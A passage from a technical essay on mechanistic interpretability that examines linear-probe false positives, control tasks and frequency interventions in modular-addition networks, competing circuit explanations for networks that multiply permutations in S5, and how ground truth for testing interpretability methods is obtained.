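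Training doesn't change this unless it removes a frequency completely. If a researcher fits and scores the probe on the same noise-free embeddings, its false-positive rate is 51 out of 51. The probe scores perfectly because 128 is larger than 113, so its score is not evidence of which frequencies the network uses.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network that receives a scrambled version of two coordinates. Once an untrained network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from it as well as from a trained one.

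### Noise, weight decay and held-out residues

A probe can read a small component only by giving it large weights, which also magnify any noise. Suppose frequency k has amplitude s in the embedding and every dimension carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible R², the share of the cosine's variance that the probe explains, is then

R² = s² / (s² + 2σ²).

Penalising the squared length of the probe's weights has much the same effect as adding noise.

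Weight decay makes the amplitudes of unused frequencies small. With the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 each epoch. A frequency with no support from the training data would fall to 1% of its starting amplitude in about 4,600 epochs, though the optimiser's small steps probably stop it from vanishing.

The table shows the expected results for a simplified embedding where the five key frequencies have amplitude 1 and the others 0.01. The last column is for a random embedding of the same overall size.

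| Probe | Key frequency | Unused frequency | Any frequency, random embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, all residues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.005 | about 0.65 |
| No noise, fitted on 90 residues and scored on the other 23 | about 1 | about 0 | about −2.4 |

Adding noise removes the false positives in the trained embedding, but the probe still recovers every frequency fairly well from the random embedding. Testing on held-out residues is a stronger safeguard, because the probe can predict a wave there only if the wave is one of the embedding's large components. For the random embedding, the probe's predictions on held-out residues are worse than always predicting the average, so R² is negative.

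Even with both precautions, a probe would probably give one false positive. The embedding of the modulo-113 transformer has a sixth strong frequency that the later layers hardly use, and a careful probe should still find it. The false positive rate would then be 1 in 51, or 2%. Measuring a rate this low takes several networks, because even a probe with no false positives among 51 independent candidates could have a true rate of almost 6%. There seems to be no published measurement of this rate for any probe.

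Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the probe in reverse, to measure how well the property predicts the network's activity. In their simulation, weight decay raised this reverse R² from 0.78 to 0.99, while the ordinary R² was 1.000 with or without it. For the cosine and sine of one frequency, the reverse R² is exactly that frequency's share of the embedding's energy, excluding the constant. It would be about 0.2 for each of five key frequencies with equal energy, and close to zero for most of the others. But Nanda and colleagues began their search for the key frequencies the same way, so the reverse probe would also flag the sixth one.

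High energy doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed, either. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the same text and probed their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 for the remainder after division by 10, testing on held-out numbers. The probe did well on a transformer and no better than chance on an LSTM (an older recurrent design), although the LSTM had more energy at period 10. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped.

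### Control tasks

The standard check on a probe's capacity to memorise is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech in the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was much better at memorising but barely better at the real task. Narrower hidden layers, fewer training examples and weight decay on the probe could improve selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy, didn't do so reliably.

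Comparing probes with control probes catches real errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes with a hidden layer seemed to read an object's colour from six language models, with the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. Control probes did as well or better on all six models.

For modular addition, the matching control is one random number per residue. Without noise, the probe gets a perfect score on the control and on every frequency, so selectivity is zero for all 56. This correctly shows that the probe can memorise, but it doesn't help to find the five frequencies in use. With noise, the control R² is about 0.09, because a random list of 113 numbers has on average 10/112 of its variance in the five key planes. This score is the same for every frequency, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. Selectivity measures how easily a probe can memorise,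 so known negatives are needed to measure how often it is wrong about use.

The control score also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy was substantially lower when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. In modular addition, a noisy probe should have a higher control score on the random model, because training confines the embedding to a few dimensions. The control R² would be about 0.65 in the random embedding above and 0.09 in the trained one.

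Control tasks don't work well with held-out residues. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task for every word it has already seen and fails on new words. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the test phrases never appeared in the training set, so the control R² was negative throughout, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score. A tester who holds out residues should report the real score rather than selectivity.

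### Later layers and other groups

After the nonlinearity, the rank argument is much weaker. The modulo-113 transformer has 512 neurons but 12,769 input pairs, so a probe could explain only about 4% of the variance of a random label for each pair. A better control gives one random label to each sum a + b, since a probe could exploit the sum there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same principle by using random labels for each position in a chain of reasoning, because success rates varied by position.

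The neurons can also cause false positives. If a ReLU neuron receives cos wa + cos wb, its output contains a wave in a + b at frequency k and another at frequency 2k with one fifth of the amplitude. Doubling the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, counting k and 113 − k as the same frequency, and none of these is a key frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the output weights of neurons tuned to one frequency contain only that frequency, so the network ignores the doubled waves. But a probe could isolate them by combining neurons with different phases. These five doubled frequencies are probably the hardest known negatives, and a tester should report them separately.

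The argument about the embedding also holds for S5. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues have 256-dimensional embeddings for 120 permutations, so a noise-free probe can read any function of the permutation, including every entry of every irrep's matrices, 120 in all. These entries can serve as separate targets, as waves do, because of the Schur orthogonality relations, which He and colleagues use in their proofs. If the matrices are orthogonal, the product of two different entries averages zero over the group, and each entry of a d-dimensional irrep has a mean square of 1/d.

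A network may use any subset of the irreps, so the ones it doesn't use are known negatives. There are only seven irreps, so a tester would need to pool results from many seeds to estimate a false-positive rate.

Even when a network uses an irrep, the individual entries of the irrep's matrices are not safe positive examples of features that are used. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), each neuron holds a combination of one irrep's entries, and the algorithm depends on which combination it holds. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports weights concentrated on particular irreps but no evidence that the network multiplies the irreps' matrices. A probe might therefore read the top-left entry of ρ(a) perfectly even though no later step uses that number.

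### Interventions on single frequencies

To find out whether the network uses a frequency, a researcher has to change that frequency and see how the answers change. In an idealised modulo-113 network whose five key frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 before any change, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, score 2.59.

Deleting one key frequency lowers the correct answer's score to 4, which is still the highest. Deleting all but one of the five frequencies also leaves the correct answer with the highest score, but only by about 0.0015, which any noise would swamp. Rangamani's recurrent network still had seven times chance accuracy with one of its six frequencies left, whereas an unused frequency on its own should give only chance accuracy.

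Changing a wave's phase is more informative than deleting the wave, because the researcher can predict which wrong answer will appear. Deletion should only make the network less accurate, which can happen for many reasons. Suppose a researcher turns the wave at frequency 52 by half a turn and leaves the others alone. The correct answer now scores 3 and the answers 16 places away score 3.89, so the network should choose one of those instead. If the researcher sets all five phases to the values they would have for a + 1, the answer should go up by one. Changing the phase of an unused frequency should do nothing.

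Deleting the direction that a probe has found can make a network seem not to need a feature when the same information remains in other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on several tasks, including tracking a running product in S3, the group of six permutations of three objects. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy on this task by at most 4.9%. But a new probe fitted after such a deletion recovered the original probe's accuracy in every case Jiang checked, so the information was still present in other directions.

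Jiang then deleted one direction after another until new probes performed close to chance. For the S3 transformer this took 96 of 128 directions on average, and deleting them removed 97% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random sets of the same size. So the network depended on the information the probes had read. But functions on S3 that average zero form a space of only five dimensions, so a set of 96 directions is far too large to identify the feature. Deleting a predicted plane is a much more precise test.

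A tester can also start from the weights. Rangamani took the directions that the output matrix uses and fitted the activations along each one with a cosine and a sine of a + b. The errors were 0.7% for frequency 47 and 0.5% for frequency 29. Because these directions are already directly linked to the output, the tester only has to find out what they represent.

The same distinction matters in a language model. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, and a probe can read the circle from its activations at the word "August". But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. It does the addition using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They tested this by changing the phases of the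 waves. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the phases to encode 6 should change the answer from July to June. Across months, weekdays and hours, the outputs moved towards the chosen targets. They had to make the waves ten times larger to get this effect, and they take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Does readability matter without use?

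*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a network represents from the information its later steps use. It cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

Information that a model represents but doesn't use can still matter, since a researcher monitoring the model may only need to know that the activations contain a property. Whether a feature is unused also depends on the task. A language model may hold a feature that doesn't help predict the next word because it helps predict later ones, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) splits the training influence behind such features into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. A failed probe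 doesn't prove that a feature is absent. One of Jiang's networks kept solving its task after the deletions had left new linear probes at chance.

The reply is right for features that training has made large, but it doesn't justify the noise-free probe. Reading an unused frequency from 113 independent vectors shows only that the embedding distinguishes the residues, which it must do for the network to add them. The sixth frequency is different because weight decay should have shrunk it almost to nothing over 40,000 epochs, so its survival suggests that it lowers the training loss a little. If so, it isn't a true negative, and the probe that finds it has revealed a small error in the ground truth.

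## Testing circuit explanations: the dispute over networks that multiply permutations

A probe can show that a network holds a feature, and changing the feature can show that the network uses it. Neither result reveals the steps from the inputs to the answer, which a circuit explanation is supposed to give. Three groups have tried to work out these steps for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to multiply permutations in S5. They agreed that the weights are concentrated on a few irreps, as representation theory predicts, but published three different explanations.

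### Matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network multiplies matrices. In their account, the embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output layer scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

Their main network used two irreps, the sign and the four-dimensional standard irrep, which comes from permuting five coordinates. The embedding of the 120 permutations had only 17 dimensions, 16 for the standard irrep and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard irrep, seven belonged to the sign and two were never active. The traces of the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the part of the neuron activations that depends on ρ(ab) for the standard irrep raised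 the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, whereas deleting the parts that depend on a alone or b alone made no difference.

They also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly, but this isn't direct evidence of matrix multiplication. They looked for the matrices in the part of the activations that lies in the span of the matrices' 16 entries. A change of basis will find them there in any network whose neurons cover all 16 dimensions, however the network computes its answers. The researchers also didn't work out how ReLU neurons would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

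### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same architecture on S5 and came to a different conclusion. They found that the number each input permutation contributes to a neuron before the ReLU usually takes only a few distinct values, and that the value depends on the permutation's coset.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that leave the object in position 5 where it is form a subgroup H, since applying two of them in a row also leaves that object in place. Applying each element of H and then a fixed permutation g gives the left coset gH, which consists of the 24 permutations that move the object in position 5 to wherever g moves it. H has five left cosets, one for each destination, and every permutation belongs to exactly one of them. Applying g first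 gives the right coset Hg, which consists of the permutations that move an object to position 5 from the same position as g does.

S5 has 156 subgroups. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched for the subgroup whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's values. For most neurons, the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the total.

To see what such a neuron could be for, write ab for carrying out b and then a, and ask whether ab moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Let y be the position to which b moves the object from position 5, and x the position from which a moves an object to position 1. Then ab moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when x = y. The value of y depends only on a left coset of b, and x only on a right coset of a. In an example from the paper, a neuron gives the five positions the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computes

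ReLU(v(x) − v(y)).

The neuron is inactive if x = y. If it is active, ab does not move the object from 5 to 1, and the output weights lower the scores of all answers that do. A partner neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where v(x) is less than v(y). Knowing which of the 25 pairs of starting position and destination apply identifies the permutation.

On this account, the network doesn't multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign, and its concentration on irreps is a side effect. A function that depends only on where a permutation moves one object, and whose five values add to zero, lies in the 16-dimensional subspace of the standard irrep. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern, accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 networks.

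### The ρ-set circuit

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both research teams had described real properties of individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together. They call their own explanation the ρ-set circuit.

A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute among themselves. For the standard irrep, the smallest one consists of five vectors u₁, …, u₅, which point to the corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. The matrix ρ(g) turns uⱼ into the vector for the position to which g moves object j. The circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair (uᵢ, uⱼ), and all the neurons share one further vector t. The score of a candidate answer c is

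S(c) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · ρ(c)uⱼ) · ReLU[uᵢ · ρ(a)t − t · ρ(b)uⱼ].

This formula contains the coset neurons. Let v(j) = t · uⱼ, a number for each position j. The ReLU's input is then v(x) − v(y), where x is the position from which a moves an object to i, and y is the position to which b moves the object from j. The factor in front is 0.8 if c moves the object from j to i and −0.2 if it doesn't, so an active neuron lowers the scores of the ruled-out answers, which are those that move the object from j to i, and slightly raises the rest.

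The next step depends on all 25 neurons being present and sharing the same t. In that case, changing a or b only changes which neuron handles which pair of positions, so the terms of the sum can be put in a new order that leaves a, b and c only in the combination g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹. This combination is the identity exactly when c = ab. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the score becomes

S = 8 − Σⱼ ReLU[v(g(j)) − v(j)].

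For the correct answer, g moves nothing, so every term is zero and the score is 8. Any other g rearranges the five numbers. The increases and decreases must cancel, so there is at least one increase, and the score is below 8. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives a score of 6, and swapping positions 1 and 5 gives 0. For every pair of inputs, the right answer scores 2 more than the best wrong one.

This circuit doesn't compute a trace. The trace of the standard irrep is the same for all ten swaps, but the circuit gives them scores from 0 to 6. Yet it would pass some of the tests that Chughtai and colleagues took as confirming their account. Over the 120 possible values of g, its scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the trace, compared with 0.77 in their network. Keeping only the part of the scores proportional to the trace would leave the correct answer's score at 8 and lower the highest score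 among the wrong answers from 6 to 4. The margin would double, so the loss would fall, as it did in their experiment.

Wu and colleagues also proved how the three descriptions of a neuron's input weights are related. A function is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup and belongs to a single irrep exactly when it is a projection of a ρ-set onto one direction, as v is here. Neither of the first two conditions implies the other, because the trace belongs to one irrep but isn't constant on cosets, and many functions that are constant on cosets mix several irreps.

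### Why networks prefer one four-dimensional irrep

S5 has a second four-dimensional irrep, the sign-standard, whose matrices are those of the standard irrep multiplied by the permutation's sign. Across 50 random seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the sign-standard. This surprised them, since the sign-standard performs better with weights of the same overall size. The selection rule derived from training dynamics doesn't explain the difference either, because it gives both irreps the same score.

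One possible reason is the number of neurons a ρ-set circuit needs. The sign-standard's matrices turn u₁ into vectors such as u₂ for some permutations and −u₂ for others, so its smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, compared with five for the standard representation. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, so the sign-standard needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons, while the standard needs 25.

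| Irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 | Often |
| First of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Sign-standard (dimension 4) | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Second of dimension 5 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

Wu and colleagues state that ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by frequency. The top and bottom of the table support this, but the middle doesn't. Chughtai and colleagues describe the three middle irreps as about equally common, although the complete circuits for these irreps range from 36 to 100 neurons.

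### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues wanted a way to compare explanations that didn't depend on their own judgement. They used compact proofs, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They found preliminary evidence that better understanding allows shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees.

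For S5, the obvious way to establish a network's accuracy is to run it on all 14,400 pairs. The shorter proof for the ρ-set explanation has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network whose weights implement ρ-set circuits exactly.
2. Compute the idealised network's margin. One pair of inputs is enough, because the margin is the same for every pair.
3. For each pair, use the differences between the two sets of weights to calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
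4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible error. The real network must give the right answer on all of them.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the possible error is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to check every pair grows with the cube. For S5, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and the full check took 2.20 seconds. These times don't include finding the explanation.

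Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and all of them reached essentially perfect accuracy. The proof based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The proof based on ρ-sets guaranteed 50.4% on average, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't have the structure in the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one vector t, and in others the circuit lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither defect and almost zero for the other 45. The researchers identified the defects after seeing the proofs fail, so they partly chose the group of 55 in hindsight. But networks without a shared t also had higher losses and larger weights, which is separate evidence that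 this defect is real.

The explanation fits other groups less well. By the same criteria, it failed for 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues also could not obtain a useful bound on the loss, which would reflect the size of the margins as well as the number of correct answers.

### How much does a failed proof count against an explanation?

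Wu and colleagues reject the conclusion that 0% against 50.4% makes the coset explanation worthless, and their own results give the best reason. In the 55 networks that fit the ρ-set explanation, the coset explanation is also true, because every projection of a ρ-set is constant on cosets, yet its guarantee is still 0%. A low guarantee therefore doesn't show whether an explanation is false or true but incomplete.

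A proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. The coset explanation specifies which permutations give a neuron the same value but not what the values are, and it barely constrains the output weights. The idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible error was much larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since there is no formal procedure for turning an explanation in words into a proof. Gross and colleagues had a related problem. When the difference between the real and idealised weights has no pattern that a proof can use, worst-case errors compound from step to step, and the guarantee becomes loose even for a good explanation.

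A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because it is a fact about the actual weights and cannot be obtained from an explanation that merely sounds plausible. It does not show that the explanation is the only good one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging such work, notes that a compact proof measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Another description of the same weights could in principle do as well on both.

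### Interventions that a wrong explanation would pass

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions on their 128 networks. They swapped the embeddings of the left and right inputs, reversed the sign of one or both, replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, and added random noise to the ReLU's inputs. Each change had the effect they expected, and they singled out the absolute value result as one that the matrix explanation doesn't predict.

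Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so each coset is either a single number or all 53. A neuron can't usefully be constant on such cosets, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks.

| Change | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
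| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The changes differ in size between the two columns, partly because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps, but every change has the same direction. Using the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases, from 0.000002 to less than a trillionth on S5 and from 0.071 to 0.0045 modulo 53.

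The absolute value has this effect because ReLU(u) equals u/2 + |u|/2. In the ρ-set circuit, the u/2 terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, since the five vectors uᵢ sum to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles every score, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. This happens whenever the u/2 terms cancel, whether or not the network uses cosets.

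These interventions could have refuted the explanation they tested, but passing them is good evidence for it only if rival explanations would fail. The scores of the ten possible swaps might have been a better test, because under the matrix explanation all ten have the same score, while in a ρ-set circuit they generally don't.

### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute has arisen over modular addition, where the features are simpler. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that networks with the same kind of circular embedding could use it in different ways.

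In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, the network multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs to reach the point at angle w(a+b), as a clock hand would. For one frequency, the score of answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)). In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points and then doubles the average's angle, w(a+b)/2. ReLU neurons can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ. The score of c is then

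|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the only difference, and it matters when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For frequency 1 and a − b = 29, the factor is 0.027, so this frequency contributes almost nothing to the answer and the network must rely on other frequencies.

The researchers compared a transformer with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. When they kept only one circle of the embedding in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. With three circles, this network got 91.4% of sums right, while the ordinary one got them all right. Because the pizza algorithm treats the two inputs alike, the researchers also measured how similar the output's gradients are for each input. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the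 ordinary one. As they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, they found a fairly sharp boundary between the two types, with some possible hybrids.

Both algorithms would pass a test that checked only whether these networks contain the predicted Fourier planes. They also give the same answers on every input.

More recent work questions whether they are separate algorithms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* treats the hidden layer as a numerical integral. Each neuron evaluates the integrand at its own phase φ, and the output layer adds up the results. The exact integral is proportional to the pizza score.

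Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They start from an earlier finding that neurons in the first hidden layer receive approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

They prove that if the two phases φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons with one frequency lie on a two-dimensional disc, the pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs lie on a torus in four dimensions, and the disc is a flattened version of this torus. Under these assumptions, the circle that the clock requires can't arise at this point in the network. In Zhong and colleagues' trained example networks, they found that the supposed clock had the same disc as the pizza, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Across hundreds of new networks, the phases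 in the two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, with no attention, learned the torus.

This is good evidence that the first layers share a geometry, but weaker evidence that the networks share an algorithm. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the gradient measure over every input and answer, it still separated the two kinds of transformer considerably, though not in every case. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary transformers receive an extra wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention doing a little of the multiplication. So the clock and the pizza may be two ends of a range, depending on how much of the multiplication attention does before the neurons.

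In an account by McCracken and colleagues (2025), all these networks carry out one divide-and-conquer procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem's way of identifying a number from its remainders. On this account, clocks and pizzas are different implementations of the same procedure. Whether two networks use the same algorithm then depends partly on how abstractly one describes them.

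### How much of a circuit claim do derived features check?

In both disputes, every proposed account was compatible with the predicted features, so knowing the features was not enough to determine the algorithm. Matrix multiplication, cosets and ρ-sets all lead to neurons concentrated on irreps, and the clock and the pizza both use circles.

The prediction that each neuron uses one irrep excludes some algorithms. The coset explanation alone would allow neurons that are constant on the cosets of an eight-element subgroup of S5, the symmetries of a square. Such functions can mix four irreps, including the trivial one, so the prediction rules most of them out. For addition modulo a prime, group theory rules out coset explanations completely. A circuit claim that conflicts with a derived feature is very doubtful, at least where the theorem's conditions hold.

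Theorems can also partly describe how a neuron's weights fit together. Wu and colleagues inspected ReLU networks trained on S5 and found the rank-one blocks, and the relation between input and output blocks, that He and colleagues later proved for quadratic networks. Here theory supplies part of the circuit as well as the features, so a researcher could judge that part of a circuit claim right or wrong.

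The theorem doesn't produce ρ-sets, though. A rank-one block only requires a neuron's input weights to have the form u · ρ(a)t for some vectors u and t. For most choices of u and t, this gives a different value for nearly every permutation, with no cosets. In the S5 networks, the vectors u come from a small set that the irrep permutes, and in the best-understood networks all neurons of the irrep share one t. Wu and colleagues give a heuristic argument that partly explains the shared t. Sharing t makes the margin the same for every pair of inputs, which the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires of the best quadratic networks. No theorem discussed here accounts for the finite set of vectors u.

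Even the features can be uncertain outside the standard setting. Zhong and colleagues found that the first four principal components of the embeddings were nearly pure waves in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the components formed lines or more complicated curves. Some of these may still be Fourier features, since principal components can mix frequencies of similar strength, and Zhong and colleagues compare some of the curves to Lissajous figures, which are made of sine waves. But they left these networks for later study, so there is not yet a reliable reference for checking circuit claims about them.

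### What counts as the circuit

The researchers who studied S5 could at least examine all 128 neurons. In a larger network, researchers first have to extract a circuit, usually by searching for a small set of components that preserves the network's behaviour when they remove the rest. This introduces choices that don't arise in the smallest networks.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined these choices in transformers with about 416 million parameters. The task was to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Sheng and Fu generated the proofs from fixed rules, using one rule for some and several for others, and randomised the names and irrelevant premises. The rules of the task are therefore known, as they are in group composition, but no theory predicts which features a network will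 use to apply them.

Sheng and Fu asked whether a dense network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero use the same circuit. When they compared the connections between components, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the extraction method always broke ties the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A researcher could therefore use the same extracted graphs to report that the two networks share a circuit or that they don't.

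Other results depended less on the method. Sheng and Fu ranked networks with different training histories by circuit size, and the rankings agreed across repeated extractions. They also identified components that appeared in the circuits for combined rules but not in those for single rules. Removing these components from a sparse network reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on proofs that used one rule.

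They advise reporting which kind of circuit a study extracted, how it did so and how it compared circuits. The S5 networks with a high proven guarantee would allow a sharper test, which neither Sheng and Fu nor Wu and colleagues carried out. Researchers know which neurons in those networks belong to the same ρ-set circuit, so they could run each extraction method on the networks and count how many of those neurons it returns.

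## What a result on group networks says about language models

Researchers build interpretability methods for language models, so a result on a network that adds numbers modulo 113 matters only if it helps predict how a method will perform on language models. All tests against a known answer share this problem, because researchers have so far obtained known answers only by making some part of the test artificial.

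### Four ways to know the answer

Instead of deriving features from theory, researchers can plant features in artificial activations, compile a program into a network's weights, or build a dictionary from human labels for one task that a language model performs.

| Source of ground truth | Who fixes the answer | Did ordinary training produce the features? | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | The researcher, who picks the directions and how often each is active | No, there is no network | The activations |
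| Compiled networks | The author of the program | No, a compiler writes the weights or a special training rule enforces the program | The mechanism |
| Supervised dictionaries | The researcher, who picks the attributes | Yes, but the list of features is a human choice | The list, and the template sentences |
| Derived features | A theorem, plus measurements of which irreps the network uses | Yes | The task |

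In an early test with planted features, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated activations from twice as many directions as there were dimensions. A simple SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the directions almost completely. The same method gave different enough results on a small language model that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

Later data with planted features imitate language models more closely. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. A few features are common and most are rare, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The best SAE detected when features were active with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 0.88. Probes trained on the same activations with the true labels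 reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAE didn't capture.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs an easier start, with exactly the right number of columns and active features, but got worse results. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for each input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a similar type that fixes the number per batch of inputs recovered three of the 3,200.

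Researchers use compiled networks to test circuit explanations. Tracr compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so the InterpBench benchmark instead contains a transformer trained to follow each program, with a penalty on contributions from parts that the program doesn't use. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 components in 84 of these networks and had language-model agents explain them. The best agent chose the right role out of five for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another agent described the overall task correctly for 83% of the networks.

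*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to predict which connections belong to a circuit. On 16 compiled networks that it hadn't seen, a connection inside the circuit typically outscored one outside it about 95% of the time. The paper also tried to add 30 more programs to the benchmark, but only eight of the retrained networks followed their program closely enough to keep. Networks of this kind therefore come from programs that a transformer can be trained to follow closely, and those programs may not be typical.

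Of the four, a supervised dictionary is the closest to a language model because it describes a language model's activations. For their task of completing a sentence about two people, Makelov and colleagues used three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and their order. The feature for each value of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. In the first version of the study, SAEs fell short of this dictionary. The 2025 version added newer types of SAE, and TopK SAEs trained on sentences from the task were competitive with it. The three attributes came from an earlier circuit analysis of the same model, so this kind of answer key is available only where interpretability research has already succeeded.

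A group network learns its features through ordinary training, and no person chooses them. The drawback is that researchers picked the task because they could derive its features.

### Scores that nearly random directions can match

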